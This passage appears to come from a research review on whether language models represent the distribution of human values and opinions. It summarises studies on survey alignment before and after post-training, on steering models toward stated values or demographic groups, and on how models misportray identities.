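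In their 2024 taxonomy, Sorensen and colleagues compared several base models with their post-trained versions. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' answers and people's answers, before and after post-training. The last column covers a 120-item personality questionnaire.

| Model | United States | Japan | Personality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
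| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

For comparison, Americans and Japanese people were 0.26 apart. Only GPT-3 improved, and only on the personality test. Sorensen and colleagues urge caution about the GPT-3 figures because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models, and they could not confirm that the two replacements they tested were a base model and its post-trained version.

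The table shows that post-training moved these models' answers away from people's. It is weaker evidence that the base models had learned what people think, because a model can get quite close to people's answers by spreading its own evenly across the options. If people split 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent, giving every option 25 percent produces a total variation distance of 0.3. Always giving the most popular answer produces a larger distance of 0.5, even though it requires more knowledge of public opinion.

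Some of the base models' results look like this kind of spreading. In OpinionQA, the answers of ada, the smaller of OpenAI's two base models, were closer than any other model's to those of every ideological and income group. Ada was also the only model whose answers didn't move towards a group's when the prompt named that group. Gemma's base version gave answers closer to those of Japanese people than to those of Americans, which is odd for a model that probably learned from a lot of American text. Sorensen and colleagues call for more work on how much of the effect is due to entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its answers.

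Lake and colleagues replied that much of the variety lost in post-training reappears in longer replies that cover several views. They examined the shift from one-sided answers to "both", and also checked whether the chat version of Llama 2 had dropped anything useful. For each of 50 open-ended questions, mostly requests for information or advice, they drew five replies from the base model. GPT-4 judged how helpful each reply was and how much of its content the chat model's reply covered. The base-model replies with the most content missing from the chat model's reply tended to be unhelpful.

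The base model also imitated the chat model when given example replies and a short summary of the chat model's reply. On the same 50 questions, the closest of five imitations shared 33 percent of its distinct words with the chat model's reply, compared with an average of 34 percent between two chat replies to the same question. This suggests that the base model could already write balanced replies and that post-training made them the default.

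This doesn't contradict the survey results, because a model that must answer with a single letter can't express several views. Lake and colleagues deliberately left out survey-style questions about identity and opinion, and they studied only models of up to seven billion parameters. Together, the two findings suggest that post-training makes replies more alike but puts more variety within each one, and that this variety disappears when the format allows only one short answer. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* warns that, for both kinds of measurement, a model's outputs can remain varied while whole viewpoints vanish, or look uniform even though the important viewpoints survive.

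### How much of the loss is reversible

*Spectrum Tuning*, a 2025 study by Sorensen and colleagues, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on more than 90 tasks, including predicting a person's next answer from their earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On tests of general ability, where each question has one right answer, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two.

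One of the tasks suggests that the problem is overconfidence. Gemma read some of a World Values Survey respondent's answers and predicted the next one. The instruction-tuned version chose the right answer nearly as often as the base version (40.4 percent of the time, compared with 42.1 percent), but it was far too confident. It gave the person's real answer a probability of about 2 percent, compared with about 22 percent for the base version (these are geometric means, calculated from the reported losses).

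The same study measured how closely the models matched whole distributions on seven datasets. Here it reports the Jensen-Shannon divergence without taking the square root, so its figures are smaller than those in the 2024 table. On GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma's divergence rose from 0.094 for the base version to 0.270 after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning increased the divergence in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, all except Llama on a task about random draws from an urn.

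These figures overstate how well the base models do, because the researchers counted only the probability on valid answers and rescaled it to 100 percent. Base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, so in practice they would often have produced something else.

Spectrum Tuning is named after the training method it proposes as a remedy. Each training example describes a source, such as one person answering a survey, and then lists many of its outputs in random order. The model learns to predict the outputs but not the description or the questions. Given only the description, it predicts best by assigning each possible output the probability that the source would produce it. As it sees more outputs, it predicts best by adjusting those probabilities to fit them. The method reduced Gemma's divergence on GlobalOpinionQA to 0.077. Across all 21 combinations, none of which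 used a dataset from training, it beat the base model in ten, tied in ten and lost in one.

The most informative result about stored knowledge came when the researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to models that were already instruction-tuned. The average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when they started from base models. Instruction tuning therefore can't have destroyed much of what the models need for this task, unless Spectrum Tuning taught it to them again. Relearning is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the test datasets came from different sources than the training data. Recovery was less complete when the models predicted from examples, where the loss on multiple-choice tasks stayed 8 percent higher than for models tuned from a base model.

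Later papers examine when these losses occur. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that steerability consistently falls further as training pressure increases. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed two versions of a model through the same three stages. One version lost its variety in the first stage, when it learned from example answers, and the other lost much of its variety in the second, when it learned from preferences between pairs of replies. The paper attributes the losses to narrow training data, since the examples came from one or two closely related models, and recommends drawing them from a more diverse set.

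### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

The survey results so far have come from token probabilities. These are exact, but many companies do not reveal them, and they describe only the letter the model would write first.

Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. At the standard sampling temperature, this estimates the same distribution as the token probabilities, but with added noise, and a few draws can easily miss a rare answer. The researcher can also ask for a long series of answers in one reply, but this is a different task because each answer can depend on the earlier ones. The model might add a B after a run of As, for example. A third method is to ask the model to state the percentages directly.

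Nicole Meister and two colleagues compared these approaches in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They first told models the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the stated probabilities, but the same models did much better when they wrote a series of 30 flips or stated the percentages. Since the prompt included the correct probability, the error can't be explained by the models lacking that information.

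They then tested five models on survey questions, with prompts that named a demographic group such as Democrats. GPT-4's total variation distance from the group's real answers was 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote 30 answers and 0.550 when measured from its token probabilities. Giving every option the same percentage scored 0.363, which was closer to the real answers than GPT-4's token probabilities were, so using only those probabilities would have underestimated how well GPT-4 could estimate American opinion.

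Meister and colleagues define the knowledge-to-simulation gap as the percentage by which a model's error grows when it writes out answers instead of stating percentages. GPT-4's error rises from 0.229 to 0.278, a gap of 21 percent. Across the five models, the gap ranged from 9 percent for GPT-3.5 to 44 percent for Anthropic's Opus. GPT-3.5 had the smallest gap partly because its stated percentages were the least accurate, so a small gap isn't necessarily good. Part of the gap is unavoidable for a model that really samples at random, because 30 random draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

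Temperature scaling corrects for overconfidence by using a single constant to flatten a model's probabilities without changing their order. It cut GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, about as low as the error from its written series. But Llama 3's error fell only from 0.495 to 0.469, so overconfidence can't fully explain the error in every model.

The stated percentages show that these models had stored real information about public opinion. But Pew publishes its results, so the models might have memorized polls without having any general account of what Democrats value. Meister and colleagues therefore also collected new data, asking 346 people how likely they were to read various books. Naming a group in the prompt helped less with these questions than with political ones. We would expect this if models rely partly on memorized polls, but also if taste in books depends less obviously on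 political values.

GPT-4's percentages had an average error of 0.204 on the political and book questions, compared with 0.250 for crowdworkers who guessed how groups would answer. Doing better than the crowdworkers doesn't show that the percentages were very accurate, because people are known to be poor at guessing what the other party thinks.

These models are now several generations old, but *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) finds the same division between base and post-trained models. Post-trained models are better at estimating the percentages, but post-training reduces the variety a model needs to imitate a population one answer at a time. The paper suggests that a base model can write as many different people, while post-training turns it into a single assistant character that has to imitate everyone else. It also acknowledges a simpler possible explanation, that post-training just makes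 outputs less random.

Stated percentages also do not show how people's opinions are linked. If a model correctly states that 60 percent of a group favours stricter policing and 50 percent favours higher taxes (invented figures), we still do not know whether the same people hold both opinions. Researchers would need those links to identify a common structure of values. *Emulate or Estimate?* therefore recommends checking whether generated answers preserve the differences between demographic groups as well as the overall totals.

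### Training on survey data

If models have the information but express it badly, a little training on survey results should help a lot. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, found that it did. They put 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and a global survey about science and health to 15 models. They then trained a small regression to correct the models' output, leaving the models themselves unchanged. The regression uses the probability that a model gives to an option to predict the share of people who chose it. For instance, it might learn that when a model puts 60 percent on an option, about 30 percent of people choose it. Finally, they rescaled the corrected shares to add up to 100 percent.

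On OpinionQA's similarity measure, scaled to 100, the correction raised scores in 94.8 percent of settings, by 16.3 points on average. For the largest model in each of five families, with no group named in the prompt, it raised the average score from 64.0 to 84.6 when the researchers sampled five answers and from 80.1 to 85.1 when the models stated percentages. The choice between these two methods therefore mattered much less after the correction. Human data from one to ten survey questions was often enough to train the correction.

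The regression doesn't take the question as input, so it can't add knowledge about vaccines or income tax. The improvement has to come from correcting a general tendency, such as putting too much probability on one option. This is good evidence that the uncorrected scores understate what can be extracted from the models. It does not show that the corrected answers contain much knowledge, because a regression can also improve a bad distribution by flattening it until the model's original probabilities have little effect.

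On the World Values Survey, the regression may have learned to ignore the model and give every option an equal share. That would explain why, when no group was named, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method had exactly the same corrected score, 80.3, although their original scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. Kambhatla and colleagues don't report the score for equal shares. Subtracting it from the corrected scores would show how much of the improvement depends on information from the models.

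Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the full distribution of people's answers to 70 percent of OpinionQA's questions. The average Wasserstein distance from people's answers was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterward on questions the model had not trained on. Using a single temperature for all questions, with no other training, reduced the distance to 0.17. Flattening the model's answer distributions was therefore enough to achieve more than half of the improvement, and the rest must involve changes that differ from question to question.

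Jo also tested whether training on one topic helps with others, using eight topics that included religion, politics, gender and the environment. Training on any one topic improved the match on practically all the others. The largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on COVID and politics, and on the culture surrounding technology after training on technology companies and AI. If training had only flattened the model's answers, we wouldn't particularly expect related topics to gain most. Jo takes the pattern as evidence that transfer depends on how topics are connected, which would fit a model that stores opinions in an organised way. But some topics may just have had more room for improvement, and applying the best single temperature to each topic first would help to rule that out.

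The training changed little outside multiple-choice questions. When Jo asked the model open-ended questions about the death penalty and universal healthcare, 100 times each, its answers did not discernibly differ from the original model's. A model can thus learn to answer surveys as Americans do without changing how it discusses the same issues. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell on almost all topics, perhaps because it had learned to spread probability across the answer letters even when only one was right.

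A second experiment trained the model on short open-ended answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess the most common replies to a poll of 100 people. This improved the match by seven percentage points on new questions and raised accuracy on the knowledge test. But the training also taught the model to be brief, and it began to tell jokes without punchlines and cut off about one story in three.

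*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that improving how models present their answers would solve the whole problem. It reports that general post-training removed about half the spread in models' answers, and that further training on the World Values Survey made the models more accurate but reduced the spread again. The most accurate model, with 70 billion parameters, predicted 57.9 percent of answers correctly but kept half of the variation found among people. The share of spread kept was 70 to 87 percent for Western, educated and rich populations and 11 percent for Nigeria. On one question, the model predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, although Kenyans' answers averaged 3.44 on a ten-point scale.

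This result need not conflict with Jo's, because the training goals can differ. Jo trained on the proportions of answers, which rewards a model for matching how often people give minority answers. A model that has to pick each respondent's most likely answer does best by choosing the majority answer whenever it can't tell respondents apart. In a group where 70 percent agree with a statement, always predicting agreement is right 70 percent of the time, while predicting agreement at random 70 percent of the time is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model can therefore predict individual answers accurately even when its answers vary far less than the respondents' do.

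Simple repairs didn't undo the collapse. Sampling at temperatures up to 1.0 made no difference, and blending the model's predictions with a prior distribution raised the share of Nigeria's spread that the model retained to only 36 percent. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* concludes that the loss occurs too deep in the model to be fixed by adjusting its output. The models may also have had little information about Nigerian opinion. Asking both the base and trained versions for the percentages on each Nigerian question would help separate these explanations. If both did badly on these questions but well on American ones, a lack of knowledge would be the likelier cause.

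## Steering a model to a stated value or personal profile

Survey tests compare a model with a population whose members hold different values. A researcher can also name a single value, such as security, or describe one person, and prompt the model to answer accordingly. Memorised poll results are little help here, so success is better evidence that the model represents what the value implies. When the prompt describes a person, the researcher can also check the model's predictions against that person's own judgments.

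### Asking for a value at a set strength

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, tested ten models, now several generations old, on 32 values from four theories. Twelve values come from Schwartz's theory, six are moral foundations such as fairness and loyalty, seven are duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, and seven are types of human rights. For a query x, a value a and a requested intensity λ, a steerable model should produce a reply y such that

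I(y | x, a) ≈ λ

where I is the measured intensity of the value in the reply. This is stricter than the original definition of steerable pluralism, because a reply can also fail by expressing the right value too strongly.

The main type of prompt, an intensity anchor, asks the model to answer one of 500 questions as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a stated principle. One such question is whether to donate a large sum to charity or spend it on a luxury.

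It is difficult to measure how strongly a text supports or opposes a value. When Kim and colleagues asked several language models to rate texts from −10 to 10, the models disagreed 48 percent of the time about whether a text supported or opposed the value. The researchers then had a judge model rank each reply among five reference texts with known scores, which cut such disagreements to 29 percent. To score the reference texts, they collected up to 10,000 texts per value, had models compare them in pairs, and fitted scores to the results, much as in reward model training. When people chose between pairs of texts, their choices matched the order of the scores 85 percent of the time.

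The ten models fell into three groups. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved little, especially when the prompt asked them to reject a value. Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss and Mistral 3.1 moved clearly toward a value when asked to endorse it and moderately away when asked to reject it. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved furthest in both directions, even on benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found a similar contrast with prompts that favoured either government power or individual rights. Gemma 3 was highly steerable in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted steering in some languages.

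Models can resist steering for different reasons. One prompt asked models to play a person who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them. Claude declined, explaining that playing this person could normalise harmful attitudes. Phi-4, which seldom refused, suggested splitting the money between the charity and the luxury. Claude's refusal shows that it understood the request, so weak steering is poor evidence that a model can't represent what the prompt describes.

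### Why some values move further than others

Steerability also varied between values. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism and most of the rights rose on request but were hard to lower. Security, which the models already expressed strongly by default, moved mainly downward. Kim and colleagues attribute this last pattern to a ceiling effect. A value with a default score of 7 on a scale from -10 to 10 can rise by at most 3 points but fall by 17. The scoring method lowers the ceiling further, because a reply can't score higher than the strongest reference text it is compared with.

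A different scale removes the ceiling. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) measured how cues such as emotional appeals changed the log-odds of a model's choice between two options. The log-odds of a probability p are

ln(p / (1 − p))

and have no maximum, so a rise from 90 to 99 percent counts as much as one from 50 to 92 percent. On this scale, models with a clear initial preference were generally easier to push further towards it, the opposite of the pattern for security. The size of the preference did not reliably predict the difference, though, and some models with very strong preferences were easier to push away from them. In 44 percent of the medical triage cases where a model had no initial preference, one option was still significantly easier to promote than the other. An emotional appeal is not the same as an instruction to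 hold a value, so the comparison is loose. It does suggest that the drop in security reflects the scale at least as much as how firmly the models hold the value.

A ceiling effect can't explain why conformity scores barely fell. Kim and colleagues also tried steering some values through their components. The average conformity score was still 4.7 when they asked models directly to reject conformity, but it fell to −1.7 when they asked them to reject its two components, following rules and avoiding upsetting others. The models could therefore write nonconformist replies, so testing each value with a single prompt can underestimate what a model can express.

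### Several values at once

People hold many values, and steering gets harder as a prompt includes more of them. In VALUEFLOW, the effects of two similar values roughly added up. When two values were opposed, models tended to favour one at the expense of the other. When the prompt set five values at different strengths, the value with the strongest positive setting largely determined the reply, and the values the model was supposed to reject mostly moved towards neutral. A model steered this way may convey someone's top priority but not the rest of their ranking.

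Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, approached the problem by separating judgment from choice. They needed a benchmark in which each reply had labels for several attributes, and they made two from existing datasets. The first, the Moral Integrity Corpus, contains chatbot replies to moral questions. Three crowdworkers had each written a rule of thumb relevant to a reply, noted whether the reply agreed with it, and marked which of the six moral foundations it involved. For each foundation, Adams and colleagues counted +1 for a relevant rule that the reply agreed with, −1 for one it disagreed with and 0 otherwise, then rescaled the sum s:

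label = (s + 3) / 6

A reply that recommends an amicable break-up scores 1 on care, and one that recommends burning all bridges scores 0. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, already included ratings of each reply's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so it tests preferences about style and quality more than values.

A target is a list of desired labels. With seven possible levels for each of six foundations, there are 7⁶, or 117,649, complete targets. The correct reply is the one whose labels are closest to the target. In few-shot comparative regression, a language model is given five similar examples with their labels and scores all the available replies on each attribute. The reply is then selected by a formula that measures how far each reply's scores are from the target. Suppose the target is 0.2 for care and 1.0 for authority. If the model scores one reply 0.9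 for care and 0.3 for authority, its distance from the target is √(0.7² + 0.7²) = 0.99. If it scores a second reply 0.3 and 0.8, the distance is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22, so the second reply is selected.

The table compares this method with describing the target in the prompt and letting the model choose between two replies. The figures are average accuracies on a sample of targets, and random guessing would score 50 percent.

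| Benchmark and model | Target in the prompt | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus, Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus, Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Models that chose a reply directly did especially badly when the target was low on every attribute, because they tended to pick the kinder or more helpful reply. Scoring the replies first largely avoided this bias. Some of the failure came from not acting on information the models had, as with the models that estimated survey percentages better than they imitated them. Scores on the moral questions were still low, even for the larger model. Each reply had only three annotations, so the labels are rough, which may limit how well any method can do.

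The random targets also differ from real people's values. A target of 0.5 for authority means the reply should be neutral about authority, but someone who doesn't care about authority would accept a reply that leans either way. Leaving the attribute out of the target is the only way to represent indifference in the benchmark. The benchmark also provides no evidence that most of the 117,649 combinations match any real person's values.

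### Inferring values from a person's judgments

Sorensen and colleagues built value profiles of real people by using a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to write a short description of the values that might explain some of a rater's past judgments. They then trained a base version of Gemma 2 to predict the same rater's judgments of new cases from that description. They trained it on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

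To measure how much the description preserves, they trained versions of the second model that received no information about the rater, the profile, or the past judgments themselves. If L is a model's average prediction error (technically, its average surprise at the true answer), then

share preserved = (L_none − L_profile) / (L_none − L_judgments)

For example, if the model's error were 1.00 with no information, 0.85 with a profile and 0.80 with the past judgments, the profile would provide 0.15/0.20, or 75 percent, of what the model could learn from the judgments. The actual figure was above 70 percent on all four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot replies and ValuePrism's moral judgments. This doesn't mean that a profile explains 70 percent of the differences between people.

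Demographic information helped little on the datasets that had it, except for the political opinions in OpinionQA, where a full set of demographics predicted better than a profile. Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into clusters that share one profile. Two clusters predicted toxicity ratings better than grouping raters by country, the best single demographic variable. Four clusters beat grouping by religiosity on hate speech and by ideology on OpinionQA. Each comparison used no more clusters than demographic groups. The clusters had an advantage because the method assigned people to them using their own earlier ratings, so the results suggest that past judgments are more informative about a person than a demographic label.

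The predictions also changed sensibly with the profile. The model gave a 92 percent probability that someone who believes strongly in individual liberty would call refusing a vaccine moral, and a 94 percent probability that someone who puts the collective good first would call it immoral. Another model correctly matched pairs of profiles to pairs of predictions like these 80 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. The researchers had picked the profiles whose predictions differed most, which made the matching easier.

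These results suggest that the values behind many judgments can be encoded compactly. On OpinionQA and the toxicity ratings, assigning each rater to one of eight profiles worked about as well as writing a separate profile for each. Picking one of eight profiles takes only three bits, although the trained model must also encode what each profile implies. Because the model also worked for people absent from its training, it must have learned a general way to predict judgments from a description. The third premise, that groups share a structure, requires this kind of transfer. VALUEFLOW shows a smaller sign of the same thing. Kim and colleagues built value profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5 percent of OpinionQA's data, and prompts with these profiles predicted the groups' most common answers 2 to 5 points better than prompts that only named the group.

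A profile may describe someone's rating habits as much as their values. The two profiles for toxicity mainly separate high from low tolerance for offensive language, and some of the profiles for PRISM describe a preference for simple or detailed answers. A similar doubt applies to the five types of people in *Do LLMs Have Values?* One type, the "Quiet Conformist", makes up 24.4 percent of respondents and scores low on all ten values, which could partly reflect a reluctance to choose high numbers. A harder test would be to write a profile from someone's toxicity ratings and use it to predict the same person's political opinions. If the profile captures values, it should help predict those opinions too.

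### Outside comments and altered activity

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) helps a model express a view by adding six smaller community models, each trained on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from news or social media. When a request specifies a value or group, every community model comments on the question. The main model picks the comment that best reflects that value or group, then answers with the comment in its prompt.

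One of its tests uses ValuePrism. The model receives a situation and a value and has to classify the value as supporting the situation, opposing it or able to do either. It doesn't have to write or make decisions as someone who holds the value would. Community comments raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 60 to 73 percent and Llama 2 13B's from 21 to 52 percent. Guessing would score about 33 percent. Llama's balanced accuracy, which gives the three answers equal weight, was 33 percent before the comments, the same as for a model that always gives one answer. The comments may therefore have corrected a bias towards one answer as well as adding a perspective.

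Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, replaced the community models with a single model whose internal activity they altered. For each of 31 values, they compared the model's activity on pairs of texts that described the same scenario but took opposite stances on the value. The difference gives a direction v, and they added a multiple of it to the model's activity h while it wrote:

h′ = h + λv

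The altered model wrote comments for the six values most relevant to the question, and the answering model received the comment closest to the requested value. Zheng and colleagues compared the results with those of Modular Pluralism and Ethos, a method from *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) that prompts one model to play several roles. The table shows accuracy on health questions in the ValuePrism format. In the last column, an altered Llama 3 8B wrote the comments.

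| Answering model | No help | Modular Pluralism | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.3% | 34.9% | 38.4% | 49.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.8% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 41.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 48.5% | 42.0% | 37.8% | 50.2% |
| ChatGPT | 65.6% | 47.0% | 48.0% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7% | 41.8% | 50.3% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.7% | 49.9% | 57.7% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72.1% | 58.2% | 48.3% | 63.9% |

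Both papers describe the unaided model as a lower bound, but it beat every method on the three newest models. Modular Pluralism made five of the seven models worse. On health questions from opinion surveys, it made all seven worse, while VISPA did best with four and the unaided model with three. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness on OpinionQA with three newer models, where Modular Pluralism scored 39 to 48 percent, compared with 51 to 57 percent for a prompt that only named the group. The most likely explanation is that a capable model does worse when it has to rely on a weaker model's comment.

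Scores from different papers are hard to combine. Zheng and colleagues measured 34.5 percent for Modular Pluralism, 37.3 for VISPA and 37.7 for Ethos on the original Modular Pluralism datasets with Llama 2 13B. The original paper had reported about 50 percent for Modular Pluralism with the same model. Prompt wording also affects the scores. When an altered Llama 2 7B supplied comments to an unaltered copy of itself, accuracy rose from 34.3 to 42.1 percent with the original wording and to 49.3 percent with a more open-ended prompt.

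When a model needs help to express a view, the source of that help affects whether we can conclude that the model lacks the view. Community models supply new text, so an improvement shows that the main model can use a perspective it is given, but isn't evidence that it already had that perspective. Llama 2's improvement from its own comments is more informative, because the steering directions came from its own internal activity and so must have drawn on distinctions it already made. Most of VISPA's results are less informative on this point because one model wrote the comments and another answered. Altering internal activity can also be a weak way to steer. When Kim and colleagues tried a similar technique on the larger Qwen3, some values shifted, but overall control was limited.

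### Is the model only following an instruction?

A model told "you value security" may talk about security simply because the prompt says so, and the ease of this kind of steering supports that explanation. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models dilemmas between opposed values, such as mass surveillance to prevent terrorism. Explicitly telling the models to follow a value shifted their priorities towards it. When the prompt instead assigned a role, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist, the models' support for a value moved in the expected direction in 93 of 100 cases.

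But following an instruction well can require a representation of the value. A model steered toward "security" has to work out from that word what a security-minded person thinks about curfews or vaccines. The objection is strongest when a judge only checks whether the reply mentions or endorses the named value, because a model can pass by repeating the prompt. It is weaker for value profiles, where the model had to predict what real people decided about new cases.

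Prompts that don't name the value help to rule out the possibility that a model is just repeating it. Kim and colleagues also gave models three short statements that a user had supposedly made or agreed with, and asked them to infer the user's values before answering. The models ranked in roughly the same order of steerability, but the largest shifts were smaller. This shows that the models can infer a value from examples, though the statements often made the value obvious. Such inferences become unreliable when another cue points to a different answer. In the *Deep Value Benchmark*, models followed a user's writing style over the user's values.

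Another check is whether steering one value changes others that the prompt doesn't mention. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values adjacent and conflicting ones opposite. If a model told to value power also shows less concern for universalism, as the circle predicts, it is using a relationship that the prompt didn't state. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, found that results depended on the prompt. With the value-anchor prompt that VALUEFLOW later extended, the ranking of values and the correlations between them agreed well with human data.

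VALUEFLOW reports that when a prompt asked for strong universalism and some conformity, conformity in the model's reply could fall below its default level. A model that treated each instruction separately should have raised conformity. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, because the same judge scored each reply on both values and may have read support for universalism as opposition to conformity. Models could also have learned Schwartz's circle of values from psychology papers. That would still be knowledge of how values relate, but weaker evidence that the models formed this structure by learning to predict people.

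A person's values also affect what they do, so a convincing simulation should link values to behaviour. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) notes that earlier studies of value prompts had not examined whether prompted values and behaviour were consistently aligned. It compares the correlations between values and behaviours in models with those in people, which is a better test than asking a model to describe the value it was just given.

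The objection is strongest against the fourth premise, that a model could use these representations to guide its own conduct, because steered answers are weak evidence of what a model does by default. Some default tendencies persist despite instructions, such as Claude's refusals and the preference for kinder replies that Adams and colleagues observed. But the defaults also depend on how researchers measure them. In concrete dilemmas, all ten models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave benevolence and tradition a higher relative priority than they did on a standard values questionnaire, and nine gave conformity a lower one.

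## Steering a model to a named group

A prompt with the words "you value security" tells the model part of the answer. If the prompt only asks the model to answer as a Kenyan or as a Republican, the model has to supply the values itself, and researchers can compare them with survey responses from Kenyans or Republicans. This is a more direct test of the first premise about steering, that the model moves toward the group's actual answers. In most of the experiments so far, naming a group changed the model's answers substantially, but the changes often didn't match how the group's members answer.

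### The fidelity score

The fidelity measure that Wu and Bodhwani use, mentioned earlier with the car-free streets, is the reduction in a model's distance from a group g after steering:

fidelity(g) = D(default answers, g's answers) − D(steered answers, g's answers)

D can be any distance between distributions, such as total variation.

Suppose a model agrees with a statement 90 percent of the time by default, while 60 percent of a group agrees with it. When the prompt names the group, the model agrees 20 percent of the time. Its distance from the group was 0.3 and is now 0.4, so the score is −0.1. The model moved in the right direction but overshot the group and ended up further away.

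The score depends on how well the model matches the group by default. A model that already matches Americans has little room to improve when the prompt names Americans, so evaluators should report the model's distance from the group with and without the prompt, as well as the difference.

Totals for a whole population can hide such a failure. In the earlier example, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another group of equal size chose answer A, and the model reversed the two. It matched the total exactly but missed each group by 0.6. If the model chose A half the time before steering, it started only 0.3 from each group, so its fidelity score is −0.3 for both.

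Wu and Bodhwani recommend two more checks. The improvement should persist when the group's description is reworded, and steering should hardly change the answers to questions on which groups barely differ. The second check is good at catching stereotypes, because a model that has learned only that two groups are supposed to disagree may give them different answers to every question.

### Early results

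Santurkar and colleagues steered models toward 22 American groups on 500 contentious OpinionQA questions. They named the group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, in a short biographical statement, and in an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question they kept whichever version came closest to the group's real answers, which favours steering because the unsteered model had only one try. The improvements were still modest. Most models improved by a similar amount for every group, so the groups they had represented worst by default were still represented less well than the others. We would expect roughly this result if naming any group made a model's answers a bit more human-like in general, without drawing on much information about the particular group.

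Durmus and colleagues asked Anthropic's model how someone from each of six countries would respond. On average, its answers became most similar to those from the country named. When they instead translated the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the answers stayed closest to those from Western countries.

The model did badly on some questions, which the average does not show. One was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, the model chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8 percent of the time and mostly answered that it depends on the situation. When the prompt named Russia, it chose "morally unacceptable" 73.9 percent of the time. In the survey, about 31 percent of both Russians and Americans chose that answer. If we count only whether an answer was "morally unacceptable", naming Russia increased the distance between the model's answers and Russians' answers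 from 0.30 to 0.43, for a fidelity score of about −0.13. The model's explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. However, 42.1 percent of Russians called such sex morally acceptable, an answer the steered model gave 0.5 percent of the time.

Naming a group in the prompt can also make the match worse on average. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested reward models on OpinionQA and found that most matched demographic groups better when the prompt did not mention the group.

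### Whose picture of the group?

The Russian example looks like an outsider's idea of Russia. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested whether models generally portray groups as outsiders do in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024). They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and, for each of 16 identities, collected answers from people who had the identity and from people imitating it. They then had four models answer the same open-ended questions from the perspective of each identity, 100 times per question.

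One question asked what it is like to have the identity in American society today. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations than to the real members' answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, this happened in just over half of the comparisons for women and Generation Z, but in fewer than a third for White people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border, which is a sighted person's idea of how blindness would affect someone's politics. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to reword it positively, probably because identity made little difference to those answers.

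Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the training text. Online text seldom states its author's identity. When a text does mention an identity, the writer may well be an outsider, so a phrase like "a blind person" is associated as much with what others write about blind people as with what blind people write. If that is right, a name that suggests an identity should work better than a label, because authors' names often appear beside their text. Names such as Darnell Pierre mostly produced answers closer to those of real Black men and women. Names helped less for White men and women.

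The models also made each group's members too alike. Across 100 replies to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the five answer categories. Raising the temperature did not solve this, because on most measures GPT-4's text became nonsensical before it was as varied as people's.

These four models date from 2023. Wang and colleagues expect newer models to have the same problems if developers train them the same way, but make no claim about models trained on data that links text to its authors' identities. So an obvious response is to train a model on group members' own writing or answers.

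### Training on members' own answers

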